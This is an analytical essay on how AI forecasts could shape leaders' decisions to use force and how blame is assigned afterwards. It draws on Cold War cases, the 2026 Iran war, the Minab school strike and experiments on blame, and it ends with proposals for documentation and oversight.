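The score may have been a fairly accurate measure of Soviet weakness. The board cites American simulations suggesting that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the warheads they needed. The Politburo could therefore have had a reasonable estimate of its own vulnerability and mistaken it for an estimate of American plans. A leader could make the same mistake with an AI system's estimate of an enemy's ability to attack, by reading it as the probability that the enemy will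 attack.

The KGB also looked for evidence that supported an existing fear. According to a historical study published by the CIA (1997), Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 and began a program called RYAN to watch for American preparations for a surprise attack. Officers ordered to find signs of an attack are likely to find some, much as Friedman's officials tended to believe whatever the question suggested. In November 1983, when NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union put air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

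The board says the extent of the computer's influence on the Politburo "is not clear". It suspects that a model presented as scientific appealed to the leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, but offers no direct evidence. The leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including new American missiles in Europe that could reach their targets within minutes. The CIA study judges that the fear was closer to genuine than to propaganda, while the National Security Archive concludes that it was both.

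American analysts were overconfident in the opposite direction. In May and August 1984, two intelligence estimates for President Ronald Reagan stated "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict, and treated their public alarm as propaganda. Reagan received a June memorandum summarizing some of the evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid, but the agencies did not change their official position. The board later concluded that the evidence had never justified such certainty, though it admitted that some of its own confidence came from information that surfaced later.

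The board wanted analysts to set out each major explanation, estimate how likely it was, and say how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose the analysts had put the chance of genuine Soviet fear at only 20 percent. If a nuclear exercise could provoke a frightened government into a catastrophic war, a president should scale it back even at odds far below 20 percent. Analysts who write "We believe strongly" that the fear is not genuine give the president no reason to consider scaling back. The best argument in either case for an outside forecast is that a system that gave a 20 percent chance would have kept that possibility under consideration.

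### What Trump heard before the Iran war

Before the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, senior aides and Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, told President Trump that Iran was weaker than it had been for decades and that this was a rare chance to dismantle its nuclear program. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal report on this advice.

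Days before the attack, Trump asked Tulsi Gabbard whether it was the right move. According to people familiar with the meeting, she warned him about the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and about a harder-line government in Iran that might be more willing to seek nuclear weapons. She also said Iran would probably strike American forces and allies across the region. Senior military leaders cautioned that a war could kill Americans and strain weapons stockpiles.

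Trump said the war would be over within six weeks. Nearly six months later it was still going on, the supreme leader's son had succeeded his father, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards were attacking ships in the strait. Ynet reports that the war has killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members.

All this evidence about the warnings comes from one newspaper report. The Jerusalem Post and The Express Tribune's *Trump ignored top-level warnings before launching Iran war* (2026) both summarize it, so they do not confirm it independently. The report's sources also spoke after the war had gone badly, when officials who had opposed it had good reason to make that known. None of the accounts mentions an AI forecast.

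Brenner wrote in April, before the report appeared, that Trump had been certain Iran's government would collapse before it could close the strait. If so, he was plainly overconfident. The outcome is much weaker evidence of overconfidence if he thought a collapse was only fairly likely. Brenner gives no source, but the promise of a war lasting less than six weeks is consistent with his account.

Brenner uses the case to argue that AI cannot change a closed mind, and compares it to 1973, when Israel's military intelligence chief was sure that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal despite ample evidence that it was about to. The comparison is fair, but forecasts might still help leaders who are less sure. Kennedy had doubts about the Bay of Pigs from the start, and a clear numerical forecast might have strengthened them.

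Trump already had several pessimistic estimates, so another one probably would not have helped. He had to choose between advisers who disagreed, and nothing in the reports suggests that he knew which of them had been right more often in the past. A system with a long record of accurate forecasts about wars might have given him a reason to prefer the unwelcome advice. But AI systems do not yet have a long record on questions such as whether a government will fall when another country bombs it.

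## Does blame move when a leader has relied on AI?

President Trump attacked Iran in 2026 after his intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, had warned him of the risks. When the war went badly, people who knew about the warning described it to a newspaper. If an AI system had produced the warning, there might also have been a saved file with a date and a percentage. That file could hurt a leader who had ignored the forecast, or help one who had followed it, because the public would have something else to blame.

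### Following or overriding a forecast

A leader follows a forecast by doing what the odds favor, given the stakes. A president who would order a raid only with at least a 40 percent chance of success follows a 30 percent forecast by not ordering it, and overrides the forecast by going ahead.

| | Ends well | Ends badly |
|---|---|---|
| Leader follows the forecast | The leader gets credit, but less if the odds looked good | The leader can point to the machine, and critics can ask why the leader trusted it |
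| Leader overrides the forecast | The leader looks wise or bold | Critics can produce the forecast |

No head of government is publicly known to have been in any of these squares with an AI forecast, but soldiers have faced similar choices with other machines. Malvisi (2026), in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early warning system showed five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve at least hundreds of missiles, and refused to report the alarm as a confirmed attack. He was right, but he later said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his log.

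People can also disagree about which square a case belongs in. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the ship's combat system had marked the plane as a fighter jet and that the crew deferred to it. The West Point study of cadets cites the shootdown as a case of a crew rejecting a correct identification. The Navy's inquiry found that the system had worked as designed and had shown the plane climbing, while some of the crew believed it was diving at them. That favors the West Point account, though the crew might have misread a confusing display. Officers would learn to trust machines less from Crootof's account and more from the West Point one.

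In *Integrators at War*, a paper on AI in decisions to go to war, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) point out that nobody can learn what would have happened if a leader had decided differently. If a president strikes first because an AI system classifies enemy troop movements as preparation for an attack, no one can find out whether the attack would have come. A leader may therefore escape blame for acting on a false alarm, but not for dismissing a true one.

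After a failure, some of the blame may shift from the leader to the AI or its maker, as some shifted to the intelligence agencies after the invasion of Iraq. Voters may instead blame the leader more, for letting a machine influence a decision about war. A leader who overrode a forecast that proved right may get the most blame, which would press other leaders to defer to AI forecasts. Reactions could also differ by audience. A president's own party might accept "the system gave us good odds" as an excuse while the opposition treats it as an admission of fault.

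### Why fear of blame favors deferring

Suppose the raid with 60 points to gain, 40 to lose and a threshold of 40 percent also carries political penalties. If the raid fails, the president loses 10 more points if the forecast favored it and 60 more if the forecast was against it. Not ordering the raid carries no penalty if the forecast was against it, but loses the president 15 points if the forecast favored it, because critics will ask why the president passed up a good chance.

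Let *p* be the president's own estimate of success, after thinking about the forecast. If the forecast favored the raid, acting is better when

60*p* − 50(1 − *p*) > −15, or *p* > 35/110, about 32 percent.

If the forecast was against it, acting is better when

60*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 100/160, about 62 percent.

A president whose own estimate falls between 32 and 62 percent will follow the forecast, even with good reasons to disagree, such as a spy's report that was not given to the system.

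The penalties are invented, but the two thresholds differ whenever the penalty for failure is higher after going against the forecast than after following it. Ambition can narrow the gap. If a success against the odds brings 40 extra points of glory, the higher threshold drops from about 62 to 50 percent. Hickok suggested that Obama's low odds made the bin Laden raid look bolder, and some leaders would like that.

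Where AI systems forecast better than officials do, a president who defers to them out of fear of blame will still decide better on average. The pressure to defer does harm where the system has little track record, as with secret raids, and where the president has information the system lacks.

### Defending a decision made at 30 percent

In the earlier example of hostages in growing danger, suppose a successful rescue would be 80 points better than waiting and a failed one 20 points worse. A raid is then better than waiting if its chance of success is above 20 percent. A 30 percent forecast therefore favors the raid, which is worth 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 20, or 10 points more than waiting, even though it will fail seven times in ten. If it fails, the president has a sound defense, but making it means telling the public how many soldiers' lives a 30 percent chance of success was worth, while critics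 only have to quote the forecast.

Suppose an AI forecast gives a hostage rescue a 30 percent chance of success. If the president orders the rescue and it fails, that number will be much harder to live with than "a fair chance" would have been. A president who decides against the rescue can be blamed too. If the hostages die, their families will ask why a 30 percent chance of saving them wasn't good enough, a question they would hardly ask about a 2 percent chance.

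A written forecast limits how far critics can exaggerate, and a written 70 percent chance of success is a strong defense if the decision fails. So leaders have reason to want only the high forecasts in writing. They could ask for the forecast by phone, stop asking when the early answers look bad, or have an aide run the question again.

If an AI system keeps its records, an investigator could see the exact question, the time and every answer, including those from reruns. General Gray's "three in ten" and the bin Laden percentages, by contrast, come from people's memories. But critics could also misuse the records. Suppose a system is asked about a raid 50 times, and its answers average 70 percent and typically vary by about five points either way. The lowest answer will usually be about 59 percent and the highest about 81. A hostile senator could quote only the lowest, just as an eager aide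 could have quoted only the highest.

### What experiments on blame have found

Researchers have tested parts of this question, mostly in studies involving doctors, cars and small sums of money. The closest match is a medical study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each of the 2,000 American participants read one of four stories in which an AI system recommends either standard or unusual care and a doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The patient is harmed in every story, and participants judged the doctor's liability.

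When an AI system recommended standard care, people judged a doctor who accepted the advice more leniently than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not lead to similar leniency.

People may have been punishing doctors for overriding the machine or for giving unusual care, since a doctor who rejects a recommendation for standard care does both. Neither explanation is enough alone, because neither giving standard care nor accepting the advice protected doctors in both pairs of stories. The results are consistent with standard care and following the machine each reducing blame by a similar amount. The two effects add up when the machine recommends standard care and cancel out when it recommends something else.

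For a president, the conventional choice is probably to follow the generals' advice. On this evidence, a president who fails after following both the generals and an AI forecast would get the most protection from blame. If the two disagreed, a president who followed either one would get little. An earlier survey experiment found that opposition from senior officers lowers public support for using force by about seven points, but nobody seems to know how much an unfavorable AI forecast would lower it.

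There is also some evidence that people are blamed less when they delegate to a machine. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022, *Hiding Behind Machines*) found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than to another person. But a president who reads a forecast and then gives the order has delegated only the estimate, so the effect should be weaker.

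In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control and either could have prevented the death. If only one had erred, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had erred, they blamed the machine less than the person.

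Blame may depend on whether the leader had a fair chance to spot the error. If a system gives a raid an 80 percent chance of success because an enemy planted false data that nobody could have detected, people may well blame the system. But if the president ignored a CIA warning that the data looked wrong, both the president and the system made mistakes, and the system should get less of the blame.

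*Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (Walsh, 2015) is a survey experiment about weapons that choose and attack targets without direct human input. When the military's use of such weapons led to bad outcomes, participants still held political and military leaders responsible, but also blamed the designers and programmers. If this carries over to AI forecasts, a president would gain little by blaming the company that built the system.

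The evidence that people blame a leader more for trusting a machine is mostly indirect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after watching both make the same mistake. People might also lose confidence in a president who relied on the algorithm. The law professor Ashley Deeks, in her contribution to a report by Erskine, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, warns that adversaries may similarly forgive human error more readily than machine error. She therefore advises states to be hesitant about deploying systems that are no more accurate than people. Her expectation is plausible, but it is not an empirical finding.

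None of these experiments tested how people judge a head of government who has read an AI forecast. A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could describe a failed raid and vary whether the odds were 30 or 70 percent, whether they came from an AI system or from analysts, and whether the president followed them. They would need about 800 people to read each of the eight versions to have a good chance of detecting a seven-point difference in support between any two.

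### Is anyone responsible for the machine's mistake?

*The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known argument that sometimes nobody deserves blame for harm a machine causes, even if people blame someone. We normally hold a machine's operator responsible because the operator knows how it behaves and can control it, and hold the manufacturer responsible if it does not work as specified. But a machine that learns can change its behavior in ways that neither of them can predict. If responsibility requires control and foresight, the operator and manufacturer have too little of both, and nobody is responsible for the harm.

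In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that no one could fairly be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. The programmer could not have foreseen it, the commander could not have controlled it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

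The argument that relying on AI moves blame away from a leader is weaker for forecasts than for weapons. A weapon that selects its own target acts before anyone can object, but a president sees a forecast before giving the order. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, worries that targeting software produces results faster than anyone can question them, but a president with three days to decide can question a forecast at length.

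Relying on AI still leaves a small gap in blame. Kennedy could not know exactly how the Joint Chiefs had reached their judgment, but he could ask General Lemnitzer what "a fair chance" meant, and he later let Allen Dulles go. A president can ask a model to explain its forecast, but the explanation may not match how the model produced it, and the model has no career to lose. If the forecast is wrong because of a flaw that nobody could have found, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the error. The head of government still has a duty to answer for the war, because that duty comes with the office and does not require fault.

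The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the reverse problem, in which people are blamed unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flying had given them little practice in the skills they needed.

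The killing of a pedestrian by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 partly fits. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been looking at a phone, but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The company suffered too. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that one accident led to the end of Uber's self-driving program.

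A president is unlikely to be a crumple zone, someone blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it, because a president has far more control than an airline pilot over what happens next. The aide who typed the question, or the intelligence officer who had twenty minutes to approve the answer, is more likely to be one. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled military decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Even without that control, the person who gave approval may be blamed for the decision.

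Toni Erskine, the political theorist who led the Australian project behind the report with Deeks's advice, rejects the idea that the machine could bear any of the blame. In *AI and the future of IR* (2024), Erskine argues that today's AI systems are not moral agents, although states and other institutions can be, and that treating machines as moral agents lets the real ones avoid responsibility. In the same project, Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams write that describing AI in human terms makes it easy to forget that people design, train and use these systems.

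I think this is the right place to start from, but it doesn't settle much on its own.

 It rules out the machine and leaves a choice among people.

Müller and colleagues divide the people involved with an AI system into developers, who build it, users, who act on it, and integrators, who fit it into a government's existing procedures. They write that after a failure, people usually blame either "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators. Their example is Japanese naval codes in the Second World War. The mathematics behind cryptography is usually robust, but Japanese operators kept reusing the same codewords for places, which helped the Americans work out that Midway was the next target. Better training and procedures could have prevented this.

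A leader could misunderstand an accurate forecast. Suppose a system gives a landing a 70 percent chance of "success", meaning that the troops get ashore, and the president takes it to mean that the enemy government will fall. The president's mistake is understandable, and most of the fault lies with whoever displayed the number without defining "success".

Legal responsibility falls mainly on the state. Deeks thinks a mistaken resort to force caused by AI will probably count as an internationally wrongful act, unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognized excuse. A written forecast could therefore be evidence for either side. A government that attacked because it expected an invasion would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable if its own system had put the chance at 30 percent. A 90 percent forecast would help its case, but much less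 if the government had never tested the system or protected its data from tampering.

An American military contractor could take a great deal of public blame for its AI without paying for the harm. Crootof writes that these contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the cost of defects. A company can also protect itself by giving warnings, because a leader who uses a system in a way its maker warned against has a poor case for blaming the maker. According to Crootof, Anthropic told the Pentagon in early 2026 that its model Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labeling the company's defense model a supply chain risk.

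### The strike on the school in Minab

The closest real test of these ideas came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, when American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base.

A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) notes two higher totals. A UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, and Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 had. The mission's figure is the best one to use because it came later and from a body that investigated the strike.

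Many people immediately suspected AI. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had become public only days before, and Claude ran inside Maven, Palantir's targeting system, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. More than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much the military had used AI in its strikes.

Officials, however, thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and called it "human error in wartime", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By 11 March, The New York Times had reported that a preliminary inquiry found that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

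A week later Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who build target lists. The compound had probably been on a list the military had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti concluded that the early suspicion of AI was wrong and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

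The Los Angeles Times then found that one analyst had noticed the change. According to The Decoder's summary, the analyst flagged it in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. In July, CNN's sources said senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

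### Was the software at fault?

Bloomberg's later investigation, summarized by EconoTimes, suggests that the software played a part. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission that Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

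This contradicts the earlier reports less than it seems to. People left a false entry in a database, the software passed it on as a recommendation, and other people approved it quickly. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI could have made the effects of the faulty intelligence worse without having created it. Albergotti was right that the original error was human, but too quick to conclude that the software wasn't at fault.

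Claude's role is less clear. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says Claude was unlikely to be the primary cause, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports an analysis that attributes the attack to old data and fast, software-supported targeting rather than a language model. Bloomberg's sources described Maven's recommendations, but EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's report doesn't mention Claude. This evidence gives some reason to blame the military for how it used Palantir's system, but very little reason to blame Anthropic.

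The Pentagon got most of the blame. Human Rights Watch said the military had "clearly" failed to take all feasible precautions. Crootof said it was a mistake to blame the technology, and faulted a deeply flawed targeting process and Hegseth's decision to close the offices that worked to reduce civilian harm. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It called the attack indiscriminate and attributed it to a reckless failure to verify the target, as Rona (2026) explains in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. Rona thinks the mission could have argued this more convincingly.

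Crootof describes a loophole that makes recklessness matter. People are criminally liable for a wartime act only if they acted willfully, and those accused of recklessness can answer that accidents happen in war. Software makes that answer easier to give, since each person involved can truthfully say that they relied on the previous step. Neither international nor American law gives the victims of an accident a remedy.

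The government had accepted no blame. In mid-October the Trump administration had still not admitted carrying out the strike, although Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). In July lawmakers had demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but by 23 October the Pentagon had not published them or said when it would. That day David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

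### What Minab can show about forecasts

At Minab, software recommended a target and officers approved it. Nobody gave Trump a probability forecast, and nothing public suggests that he considered the school at all. The case therefore offers some evidence about how a government and its critics argue over blame when software has contributed to a disaster, but none about how voters would judge a leader who had followed or overridden a forecast.

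Officials blamed human error, even though the public was ready to blame AI. One possible reason is that the evidence available in March pointed to human error. Another is that the military depended on the software for thousands of other targets, and blaming it would have cast doubt on all of them. If the second reason played a part, the anonymous analysts were serving as a moral crumple zone for Maven, taking the blame in its place. A White House that had come to rely on a forecasting system might protect it in the same way, by blaming the aide who had asked the question badly.

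Minab also gives some support to the idea that people get blamed for trusting a machine, though Bloomberg's sources accused staff officers of this, not anyone senior. Senior officials were accused of dismissing warnings. Those warnings came from people, but a president who overrode an AI forecast would face much the same accusation, and the dismissed warning would have included a percentage.

Central Command responded to the disaster by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts had already proposed automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything suspicious. Such checks might well have saved the school. They will also make it harder to excuse a commander who attacks despite a machine's warning, and commanders will know this.

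## What would keep responsibility with the leader?

The Pentagon's silence about the Minab strike left the public unable to tell who had relied on what, and the same could happen if a president orders a raid after reading an AI forecast. Researchers and officials have suggested several remedies, most of them inexpensive. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on a head of government, so the evidence comes from past crises, other kinds of work and forecasting tournaments.

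### Writing it down before the order

Before giving the order, a leader could write down the forecast, their own estimate of success and their reasons for acting. This record would guard against mistaken or self-serving memories. Many of the odds reported for the Bay of Pigs and Abbottabad depend on memory.

In a crisis, the record could fit on one page. Leon Panetta's handwritten memo before the bin Laden raid shows that a busy official can write one that short, though it gave no probability or reasons. An aide would attach the exact question put to the AI system and every answer, including those from reruns.

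The leader's own estimate is the most important line in the file for assigning blame. In the 2025 policy report that Erskine edited, Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis point out that organizations can easily document an algorithm's output and cite it as the deciding factor, even though nobody can audit some of the steps behind it. If the file contained only the system's estimate of 70 percent, a president could claim to have followed the machine. That claim would be much harder to make if the file also contained the president's own estimate of 60 percent and the reasons for it.

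A well-documented approval can still rest on poor evidence, as *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out. But an investigator who has the written reasons can at least ask whether the evidence available on the day of the approval supported them.

Tetlock and Mellers warn that people who must justify a judgment they have already made tend to defend it instead of examining it. A leader who waited until the morning after a decision to write down the reasons for it would therefore mostly be defending it.

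### Naming the threshold before seeing the odds

A leader who sees a 43 percent forecast can easily decide that 40 percent was always enough to act on. Tetlock and Mellers describe how partisans ask "can I believe this?" about welcome claims and "must I believe this?" about unwelcome ones. Writing down a threshold beforehand makes it harder for the leader to adjust it to fit the forecast.

The leader would not have to put a price on lives, because the threshold implies one. Rearranging the formula *t* = C/(B + C) gives

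C/B = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A president whose threshold for acting is a 40 percent chance of success treats failure as two-thirds as bad as success is good. At a threshold of 20 percent, failure counts as a quarter as bad, and at 70 percent, 2.3 times as bad. If the ratio looks absurd, the president should change the threshold before anyone produces a forecast.

Advisers who know that the president needs a probability of at least 40 percent before acting may adjust their estimates to 41. The leader should therefore keep the threshold private until the advisers have given their estimates.

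A more serious difficulty is that the stakes change with the plan. If Kennedy had written down a threshold for the Trinidad plan, it would have been too low once the landing moved to the swamps at the Bay of Pigs. It might still have helped, because anyone revising it would have had to ask what would happen to the survivors if the landing failed.

Doctors use thresholds, but whether a president would stick to one under pressure is anyone's guess.

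### Keeping the AI and human estimates apart

Analysts would commit to a number before seeing the AI forecast, and staff would run the system without giving it the analysts' views, so that neither estimate influences the other. The leader would then see both estimates and the reasons for any gap before seeing a combined figure.

Some experimental support comes from a much lower-stakes setting. In *To Trust or to Think?*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system. People relied less on wrong advice when the system made them think before accepting advice, for instance by deciding for themselves first, than when it simply showed them the advice and an explanation. They liked these designs less, though, and a hurried White House staff might well drop them.

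Full independence is probably out of reach, because analysts will use AI tools for their research anyway. They could at least say which ones.

### Keeping score and training the users

Scoring past forecasts shows a leader which forecasters to believe. The scoring has to happen before the crisis, so that an aide can report how often events happened when this system, or this agency, put their probability at 60 percent.

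Raids alone would never supply enough cases to test a forecasting system. Even if a system correctly gave each of ten raids a 70 percent chance of success, the share that succeeded would typically differ from 70 percent by about 14 points through luck. With 200 forecasts, the typical difference would be about 3 points. Governments would have to score forecasts on the smaller questions around each crisis, such as whether an ally will open its airspace or a rival will recall its ambassador. Forecasts within one crisis tend to be wrong together, so 200 of them would give a leader less evidence of the system's accuracy than 200 unrelated ones.

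The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Collaborative Intelligence* notes that the early tournaments chose questions that were easy to score, which made them less useful to policymakers. It proposes having officials from the National Security Council and the Pentagon help write the questions. It also reports that attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis have "fallen flat", largely because of internal politics. Tetlock and Mellers argue that even a modest chance of somewhat better forecasts would still repay a program costing millions, because intelligence costs tens of billions of dollars a year and failures can cost far more.

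Calibration training would be even easier to provide. Reading Friedman's two-minute text made officials slightly less overconfident. The Federation reports significant gains from basic training in the early tournaments and wants courses for senior leaders on using probabilities. A new president could take a 30-question quiz in the first month and see the results privately. Without practice, the benefit would probably be small a year later. Tetlock and Mellers name weather forecasters and racetrack handicappers among the few groups with good calibration, and both learn quickly and often whether they were right.

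### Judging the decision as well as the result

Process accountability means answering for how one reached a decision, and outcome accountability means answering for how the decision turned out. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so an official whose gamble succeeded rarely has to explain it. Officials who expect blame for every bad result may also avoid risks worth taking.

In early experiments reported in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996), having to explain one's method improved some aspects of judgment, while having to answer for results did not. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience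 that cares about accuracy and method and whose views they don't know. A congressional hearing after a failed raid meets almost none of these conditions.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their method, their accuracy, both or neither. People who answered for accuracy forecast better than people who answered for method, and the gap grew over time, but the method group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others. People who answered for both forecast better than the method group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

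Feedback is the most likely explanation for the difference. Ten months of scored questions provide much more evidence of skill than a short experiment or a single raid. If that explanation is right, governments should judge forecasters mainly by their results over many questions, and leaders' individual decisions mainly by how they were made. This recommendation goes beyond what the experiments tested, since no participant was ordering anyone into danger.

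Reviewers could read the leader's page before learning how the operation ended, at least when the operation was secret. They would also have to review successes, such as the bin Laden raid, or officials would learn that they are questioned only after failures.

Leaders can use process as an excuse, though. A government could consult everyone, follow every procedure and still start a foolish war. Voters are also entitled to judge a president by results, since they live with the consequences. Leaders should therefore be judged on both process and outcome.

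### Would leaders stop asking?

All of this gives leaders a reason not to ask for odds, because a president who never requests a forecast can never be shown to have ignored one. At a June 2026 conference, Philip Tetlock described the same incentive among prominent experts (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). When they give numbers, he said, "The best they can do is tie", and more often they risk losing status.

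The strongest reason to doubt all these measures is that officials may avoid keeping records or destroy them. American officials kept almost nothing on paper about the odds that Osama bin Laden was in Abbottabad, and a CIA director burned most copies of the harshest report on the Bay of Pigs.

The best answer is to take away the leader's choice of whether to get a forecast. If the rules required staff to obtain one for every planned use of force, a missing forecast would need explaining. Staff could seal the written forecast for some years and give a copy to a second institution, so that no single official could destroy the record. An inspector could publicly confirm within days that the forecast exists, without revealing its contents.

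If the page is sealed, voters might not see it until after the next election. The presidential commission on Iraq's weapons reported after an election, which suited the president. Showing the page to a legislative committee in closed session within a year would be a reasonable compromise. A leader could still ask for the real odds by telephone and let the staff file something bland. The rules would make that riskier but could not prevent it.

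### What do governments already require?

American intelligence analysts already work under a written standard, which Congress required in 2004 after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken Iraq estimate, according to the National Intelligence University. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to express likelihood on a seven-step scale, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). They must explain what causes their uncertainty, and they may not combine a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence. Agencies must point out significant disagreements to the reader.

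The scale's words are still too coarse for a decision. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 45 percent, so a president who would act only at 40 percent or more could not tell from the word whether to act. Analysts may also ignore the scale. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments says a tiny percentage used it and calls it restrictive and cumbersome, though this is one person's experience.

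A separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes intelligence staff accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the material they receive, unless secrecy or security prevents it. The directive binds the agencies, not the president, and most of it does not apply to free public AI tools that anyone can use on the same terms. For both reasons, it might not cover a presidential aide's question to a chatbot.

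International commitments are looser. The United States drew up a political declaration on military AI in 2023, which 32 states had endorsed by that November, but it is not legally binding. Endorsing states should give military AI well-defined uses, test it within those uses, and train the people who use or approve it to resist automation bias. According to Steene and Jenks (2023), one of them an official who helped develop the declaration, in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, it covers systems that help defense leaders decide "from the battlefield to the boardroom". A forecasting program in a defense ministry would therefore be covered, and using one tested on elections to judge a commando raid would be hard to reconcile with the commitment to well-defined uses. It is unclear whether a head of government is among the "personnel"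 who need training.

The 2025 policy report is the most relevant because it deals with decisions to go to war. In it, Erskine writes that advice from AI "neither redirects nor dilutes" the responsibility of political and military leaders, and recommends that governments state this explicitly. Erskine also recommends that designers build in reminders of a system's limits and avoid making it seem human. Australia's defence department funded the research and officials discussed it with the researchers, but the recommendations are not government policy.

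In 2026 the presidents of the United States and China discussed human control of AI. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He repeated the point in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained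 how the agreement would work.

### Is it enough that a human decides?

A rule that a human must make the final decision is worth having, above all for nuclear weapons, because it rules out a launch that nobody ordered. But it does little about how forecasts affect responsibility. People made the decisions on the Bay of Pigs, the invasion of Iraq and the strike on Minab, and disputes over blame still followed all three.

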